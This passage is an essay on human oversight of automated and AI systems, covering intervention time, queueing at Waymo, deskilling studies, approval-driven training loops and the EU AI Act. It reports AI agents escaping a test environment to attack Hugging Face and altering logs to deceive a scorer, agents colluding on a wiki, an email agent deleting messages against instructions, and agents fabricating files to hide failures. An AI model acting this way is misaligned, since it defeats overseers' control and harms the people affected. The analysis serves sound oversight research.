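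n + u + d + a + r < T.

A clearer display can shorten n and u, but not r. Designers can also lengthen T, for example by keeping deleted files for a month.

Suppose a car using driver assistance is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour (25 metres a second) when a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 45 metres. That leaves the driver 55 metres, or 2.2 seconds, to notice the lorry, realise that the car will not brake, decide to brake and move her foot to the pedal. If she takes 2.7 seconds, she hits the lorry at about 47 kilometres an hour.

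*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automated driving. They were faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road. Drivers may need longer when the car gives no warning, because they have to notice the problem without an alarm. Designers also have to allow for drivers who are slower than average.

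### Three cases in which the time ran out

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published this timeline in its 2019 report:

| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system identifies a collision risk and starts a one-second delay |
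| About 1 second before | The safety operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. But nothing alerted her until the delay ended. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so the operator was the only backup.

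At about 44 miles an hour, the car needed some 28 metres to stop under hard braking, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. By the time the system identified the risk, the car could no longer stop in time, although braking at once would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 miles an hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was inattentive for reasons familiar from research on monitoring, and the board also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent this.

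The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

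In another report, from 2019, the NTSB explained why the assumption was unrealistic. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unwanted nose-down movement alone, but in the accidents the faulty sensor also set off several other alarms, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. On the Lion Air flight, the captain countered the software repeatedly for several minutes without identifying the cause.

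The Ethiopian crew understood the problem well enough to follow the remedy Boeing had recommended after the first crash, and switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that should have moved the surface back. They restored power to the motor, the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

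Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had more time. On 1 August 2012, it began trading with new software that a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. According to the 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an old, unused function on that server sent orders continuously. In 45 minutes, the firm made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

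Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but it had not been designed to send alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading was under way, staff noticed the trouble and, before they understood the cause, removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers as well and made the losses worse.

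### Correcting with old information

A correction can also make matters worse when the person has diagnosed the problem correctly, if her information is old. Let e(t) be the size of an error at time t. If she corrects it at a rate k, using information that is τ months old, the error changes at the rate

de/dt = −k e(t − τ).

The error always shrinks when there is no delay, and faster for larger k, but with a delay it settles to zero only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the error keeps swinging around zero by a constant amount, and if the correction is any stronger, the swings grow. To derive this limit, suppose the constant swing has the form cos ωt. Its rate of change must equal −k cos(ωt − ωτ), which requires ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2.

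If the owner of a bottle factory gets sales reports that are six months old, k has to stay below about 0.26 a month. Suppose customers buy 1,000 bottles a month and he has had 1,200 surplus bottles for some time. Each month he makes 1,000 bottles minus k times the surplus in his latest report. The equation gives three different outcomes:

| Correction rate k, per month | kτ | Stock after six months | Later course |
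|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 768 surplus | Surplus shrinks steadily, to about 410 after a year |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 240 short | Shortage peaks at 840, then a surplus of about 550; the swings die out |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2,400 short | Shortage peaks at 3,000, then a surplus of about 6,700; the swings grow |

At the highest rate, the owner underproduces by 600 bottles a month. The surplus is gone after two months, but his reports still show it for another six, so he keeps cutting production. By the time he hears of the shortage, it is larger than the original surplus. He then overproduces for just as long, again because his reports are old. In a real factory, output cannot fall below zero, which would eventually limit the swings but not stop them.

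He has three options. He can make small corrections and accept a surplus for a year or more. He can get newer reports, since with week-old information he could safely make corrections about 25 times as large. Or he can record the cuts he has already made and subtract them from the reported surplus, so that he does not correct the same error twice. The third option needs no new information from outside, but it fails if demand changes in the meantime.

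Wiener's worry about time scales was that people would intervene too late. A natural response is to intervene more forcefully, and the equation gives the conditions under which this backfires.

### Queues for human help

When many machines depend on a few people, each machine may also have to wait its turn. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one operator answers them at an average rate of μ an hour, with answering times that also vary at random. The average time between a request and the end of its answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For an operator who can answer 60 requests an hour:

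| Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy (%) | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92 | 12 minutes |
| 59 | 98 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 100 | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 50 to 59 requests an hour, which is less than a fifth, makes the wait ten times as long. A manager who wants operators to be busy nearly all the time must therefore accept long waits. Sharing a queue helps somewhat, as two operators who together receive 118 requests an hour would answer in about 30 minutes on average instead of an hour.

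A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If 90 requests arrive in one hour, the operator ends that hour with about 30 unanswered. When the rate falls back to 50, she reduces the backlog by only ten an hour and needs three hours to catch up.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and the outage caused a spike in these requests that the workers could not answer promptly.

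In a filing to California's utilities regulator the following month, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights were out from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above normal, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. In total, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark lights.

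In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. that same evening. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city also counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

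Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. This is consistent with a backlog, since suspending a taxi service does not clear the cars already stopped in the road, though some people may have reported late. Stanford CIS also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker might have to free one car before helping the next. The simple queue model assumes that requests arrive independently, but in a power cut the cars all send requests at once and then block one another.

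Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. None of the seven companies that replied to the senator's inquiry disclosed how often its remote staff step in, so the rates that follow are hypothetical. If each request took one minute to answer, the assistants could handle 4,200 an hour. That would be more than enough on a normal day, but if 800 cars each sent a request every ten minutes, the assistants would receive 4,800 an hour.

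Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That seems right, but the rule about when a car should ask for confirmation also contributed. Waymo says it adopted these requests out of caution early on, and that they worked in smaller outages. When hundreds of cars are already in the queue, however, a car waits much longer for an answer. In Horvitz's terms, the penalty for asking rises with the length of the queue, so a car should ask less readily as the queue grows. Waiting is also unsafe if the car is blocking an ambulance.

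Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can notice a surge sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the surge by making cars there ask less often. Neither change speeds up the hotline. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had increased hotline training and begun to rank problems by urgency. The company did not tell them when it would be able to respond faster.

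### How long AI agents act before anyone finds out

Remote workers at Waymo at least knew that cars were waiting, because the cars asked. AI agents that go wrong without asking can continue until somebody happens to discover it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

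| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
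| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI's discovery came twelve days after the main attack began and seven days after its peak ended. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. It announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. When OpenAI enquired the next day, it could presumably have stopped the agents, but it did not know they were its own. Wiener's comparison with a patient who has sound muscles but cannot sense his body's position fits this case closely.

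OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is consistent with the alert of 19 July, but by then the attack had been over for days. The company later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concluded that the safeguards the company runs on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had left those safeguards off to measure what the agents could do. The claim is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, made once it knew what to look for.

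People struggle to keep up even when they are watching, because the agents take so many actions. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 49 hours just to read them. The agents had also altered records of their actions to deceive the program that scored the test, so that person could not have relied on everything she read.

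Another incident took longer to become public. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange tips about their tasks. Outside researchers found this in late August, according to a Reuters report quoted by Common Dreams. OpenAI officials had learned of it some weeks before the report appeared, but the company did not say when (Fortune, 2026), so the length of the internal delay is unknown.

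Both cases come from one company's tests, and incidents that someone quickly discovers and stops may never make the news. So the cases don't establish a typical delay, but they show that the delay can be days or months even when the actions take seconds.

### The researcher who ran to her computer

A person who immediately notices an agent doing something wrong may still be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It began deleting them anyway. She sent orders to stop from her phone, but it continued, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. The agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own message in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls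 moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

Yue says her large inbox filled the agent's working memory, so the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. She had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. This account rests on her own posts and screenshots, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported by her.

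According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command that halts it when it receives the plain message "stop". She had apparently phrased her orders differently. If so, she could have halted it from her phone but, like Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, did not know the exact command, and few people would look it up while their emails were disappearing.

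Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into a file that survives such summaries. The agent is now less likely to lose the rule, but it could still fail to follow it. If Yue had given the agent access to read and label emails but not delete them, losing the rule would have done no harm.

### Buying time

These cases suggest four design principles, each of which changes a different part of the inequality.

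**Making actions reversible gives people more time to step in.** If an agent moves emails to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, people have 30 days to recover them instead of a second. The period has to be longer than it takes somebody to notice the mistake, which could have been months for the wiki. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending private data to a stranger or hitting a pedestrian.

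Limiting how fast a machine can act reduces the harm it does before it stops, which is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the total delay. If Yue's agent could have deleted only ten emails a minute, and she had needed five minutes to reach her computer, she would have lost 50. A limit on total damage can also halt a machine. The SEC found that Knight had no control that automatically halted its orders when they exceeded a set financial limit. If the losses built up evenly, a $20 million loss limit would have stopped trading after about two minutes. Both kinds of limit also slow down useful work, and one set too low can do harm if it halts a machine at a bad moment.

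**Committing in stages** means the machine first does a small part of the job, and somebody checks the result before it continues. A coding agent could delete five old branches and wait a day before deleting 50 more. The first check catches only problems that appear on a small scale. Yue's test inbox was too small to fill the agent's memory, and smaller outages had not overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. Each later stage therefore needs its own check, especially where the amount of work increases sharply.

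**A stop should work from wherever the person is.** She should not need to find a particular computer or remember an exact word, and the stop should not depend on the machine interpreting her message correctly. It must also leave things in a safe state. Stopping an email agent usually does, but a stopped taxi can block a fire engine, and switching off the motor in the 737 MAX left the tail surface in a dangerous position.

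Zhu and Cai recommend similar measures for AI agents, including rate and spending limits, saved states to return to, and recovery procedures. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Uber's operator had a brake pedal, for example, and OpenAI could switch off its own agents. A better test is to cause a fault without telling the operators when, and measure how long they take from the first sign of it to make the machine safe.

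### When the machine should override the person

All four principles are meant to give a person enough time to act, but sometimes no design can. A fighter pilot who turns too hard may lose consciousness while the aircraft dives toward the ground. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic system that continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

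In one of these cases, a student pilot blacked out during a training flight over Arizona in 2016. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the dive and repeatedly radioed him to recover. The instructor understood the danger but had no control over the student's aircraft. The system pulled it out of the dive.

MCAS, the software in the 737 MAX, also moved the controls without a command from the pilot, and people died as a result. Several differences from the F-16 system explain the opposite results. The F-16 system acts only at the last moment, when a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. Its designers gave avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot priority over preventing crashes. A false activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climb, and the pilot can override it. MCAS could act on data from a single faulty sensor, and it pushed the aircraft towards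 the ground again after the pilots had corrected it.

A designer can justify letting the machine override the person if she cannot respond in time, the machine detects the danger reliably, and a mistaken override does little damage. Emergency braking in cars often meets the first condition, though a false alarm on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. An automatic halt to trading would have met all three at Knight Capital, where a few minutes of lost business would have done far less damage than the erroneous orders did. Deleting a colleague's branch meets none of them, since the agent can wait for an answer, cannot tell reliably whether the branch is still in use, and may destroy work that exists nowhere else.

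## How long use changes the person and the machine

A driver whose car has done most of the steering for five years may steer badly when she has to take over, even with plenty of warning. The car may have changed too, if its manufacturer trained later versions on records of what drivers accepted. Neither change would be visible on a single trip.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) traced the change in the person to how designers divide the work, mainly in the control rooms of process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave them the rest. Operators must then watch that the automation works and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over, and that people were never good at this kind of watching.

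Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a novice. When a reading surprises her, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. She also needs more skill than usual, because she normally takes over when something has already gone wrong.

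An operator also needs knowledge, and people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they understand and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

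Even an operator who has kept all her skills has to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been watching may be "out of the loop", meaning she has lost track of the situation. If she then has to act quickly, she has very little information to act on.

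Watching is hard for the reasons Mackworth's experiments had shown, and making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw the more basic difficulty that operators can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because companies install computers to decide faster than people and take more factors into account. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

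### Her remedies

Bainbridge matched her remedies to the speed of the failure. A plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.

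She suggested that operators preserve their manual skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well as set responses.

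An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so it should report unusual movements in the variables it controls. It should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. If a person has to check its decisions in detail, it should make them using methods and a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

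### Doctors with the AI switched off

If long use of a machine weakens people's skills, they should do worse with it off than they did before they started using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the doctors worked with or without it depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

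| Period and method | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4 |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3 |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

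However, the doctors also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the AI on than they had before it was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant. Either their own performance fell by more than the AI could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of about equal length, so the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

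Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI and only a few months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They might reverse such a change in attention much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. In 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

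| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss in Poland might be temporary. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

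Other studies are more reassuring, with similar limits. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a study by Okumura and others found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result. But doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for doctors who trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in one study, the Polish one. Skill loss from AI in medicine is therefore a reasonable concern, but nobody has yet established that it happens.

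### Learning to program with an assistant

Bainbridge also worried about successors who never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this concern with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the library, and a random half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

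The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the study gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent, a slightly larger gap. The AI group was not significantly faster. The groups differed most on debugging, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn from the results of their own actions. Debugging is also the skill a supervisor of a coding agent needs when the agent's code is wrong.

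Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (min) | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
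| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. So the assistant did not prevent learning in people who used it to understand the code. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

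The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. The quiz measured what they failed to learn in that time, but not whether they would have caught up later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, which don't require the user to think out a series of questions, but they did not test one.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. People asked for help more often when it cost less.

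Results from ordinary work are harder to interpret, since two people can produce the same AI-assisted program while only one learns from it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to entrants in supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns, which are indirect evidence of how each person used AI, were consistent with the supervised contests selecting people who used it alongside practice and screening out those who used it instead of practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

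### When approvals train the machine

In Bainbridge's argument, the person gets worse while the machine stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a weakened overseer may also change the machine. The process they describe has five links:

1. Long use of AI weakens a person's skills and attention.
2. She approves more quickly, for example because an explanation reads fluently.
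3. Developers treat her approvals as successes and train on them.
4. The system comes to produce what people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
5. This output weakens her judgement further.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval, which is easy to record, differs from properly checked correctness. Suppose an agent can offer either a wrong plan that reads smoothly or a correct plan that lists its uncertainties. A reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent of wrong actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, approves the wrong plan 86.4 per cent of the time. If the listed uncertainties lead her to refuse more than 13.6 per cent of the correct plans, training on her approvals favours the wrong one. If she stopped 90 per cent of wrong plans, training would favour the wrong one only if she also refused more than 90 per cent of correct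 ones.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links is uneven. The studies of programmers and puzzles support the claim that some uses of AI reduce learning, but the colonoscopy results don't settle whether experienced people lose skills. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the test compared different people and lasted hours instead of months.

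Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by the tasks they complete and by how often users disapprove. This doesn't mean that any particular developer trains an agent on clicks at permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI models. They take this as a sign that human feedback will become a less reliable corrective, but the shift would also mean that fewer approvals from tired users reach the training data.

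The claim that training then produces more persuasive output rests mainly on studies of what people like. In one, models agreed with users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted those models. In another, people gave good ratings to conversations with Claude after which their beliefs or actions matched reality less well. These studies show that ratings can reward the wrong thing, but they do not make the comparison the argument needs, between a system trained on tired reviewers' approvals and one trained on alert reviewers' approvals.

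There is a little more evidence that easy output weakens judgement. In the study of agents' records, people seemed surer of wrong answers when the interface showed green ticks. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files, and suggest that an agent could keep its errors where it predicts its overseer won't look. Researchers have observed the hiding, but the idea that agents would aim it at a tired reviewer is conjecture.

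Researchers could test the central links in this loop by training one copy of an agent on approvals from early in long review sessions and another on approvals from late in them. Fresh reviewers would then judge both copies' plans. If the loop is real, they should approve a larger share of the wrong plans from the copy trained on late approvals.

### Will people adapt, or stop being needed?

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned when to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works through a plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust, and cite users' own reports of mental decline and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The difference between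 searching and supervising is real, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone has become worse at catching an agent's errors. Delayed feedback is a stronger reason to doubt that people will adapt. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment learned where their program went wrong because they lost money each time they accepted a wrong answer. A programmer who approves a harmful deletion may not find out for weeks, which leaves her little feedback to learn from.

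Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but answer that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The study of agents' records supports them, since a clearer interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. Their answer is less convincing for tools that do the checking themselves. They recommend automated checks only for matters that need no judgement, but Anthropic's check judges risk and stopped far more of the planted commands than people did.

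The third objection is that well-aligned systems won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also point out that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the preferences come from people who are no longer checking. This last point is their best answer because it applies however capable the systems become. But it applies only to training that relies on such preferences, and a developer who could verify results independently would avoid much of the problem. The objection fails for present systems anyway, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

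### Practice, rotation and other remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, many of them from earlier research on automation, and call on others to evaluate them for AI agents. Some evidence supports several of these remedies, though it comes mostly from other settings.

Bainbridge long ago proposed that people regularly practise without the machine. The programming experiment supports this for newcomers, since those who worked unaided learned more. Employers would have to make sure that people actually work without AI during practice. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after a stronger warning. Unaided work also takes time, and four of the 26 programmers without AI in the main study did not finish the second task.

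Rotation can mean moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish centres already did something close to the second, because the AI was off on some days. If the AI caused their lower detection rate, alternating between days was not enough to prevent it. But if the rate fell because the patients were different, the study provides no evidence about rotation. The Norwegian results suggest trying longer periods without AI, but a trial would have to compare schedules directly.

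Employers could also watch how people review. Warning signs include shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate and a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for a minute without reading it. Bainbridge had a related concern that if artificial failures are used to keep operators alert, operators will see the computer fail more often and stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that risk.

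Some remedies don't suit a person working alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an output should not also benefit from it, but a programmer using a coding agent wants the work finished and is usually the one who approves it. A second reviewer for consequential actions would help, but this would take a colleague's time.

The most direct way to protect the machine is to audit people's approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing these approvals with independent measures of how well people were checking. A developer could leave out approvals from any reviewer who had recently missed a planted error. This would keep the reviewer's lapses from shaping the next version of the agent, though it would not restore her attention.

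## Laws that require human oversight

Some laws require employers to have a person oversee the machine, though employers can choose whether to rotate reviewers or plant test errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard that US policymakers are quickly adopting for AI in government. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, contains a similar requirement.

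### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems that serve as safety components in products with their own EU safety rules, and systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, such a system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

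- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that recommends whether to stop a family's benefit. The software company, as the provider, must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. Before selling it, the company must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both.

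The agency is the deployer, and under the European Commission's *Article 26* it must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software, tell claimants that it uses the software in decisions about them, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. If each checker misses half of the false matches, a quarter get past both when their errors are independent, but the second check catches far fewer when the same close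 resemblances fool both people.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that governance frameworks in general offer little on whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements each time they have to decide.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards that would help companies comply and in the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems.

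| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for the listed uses, such as hiring or access to benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
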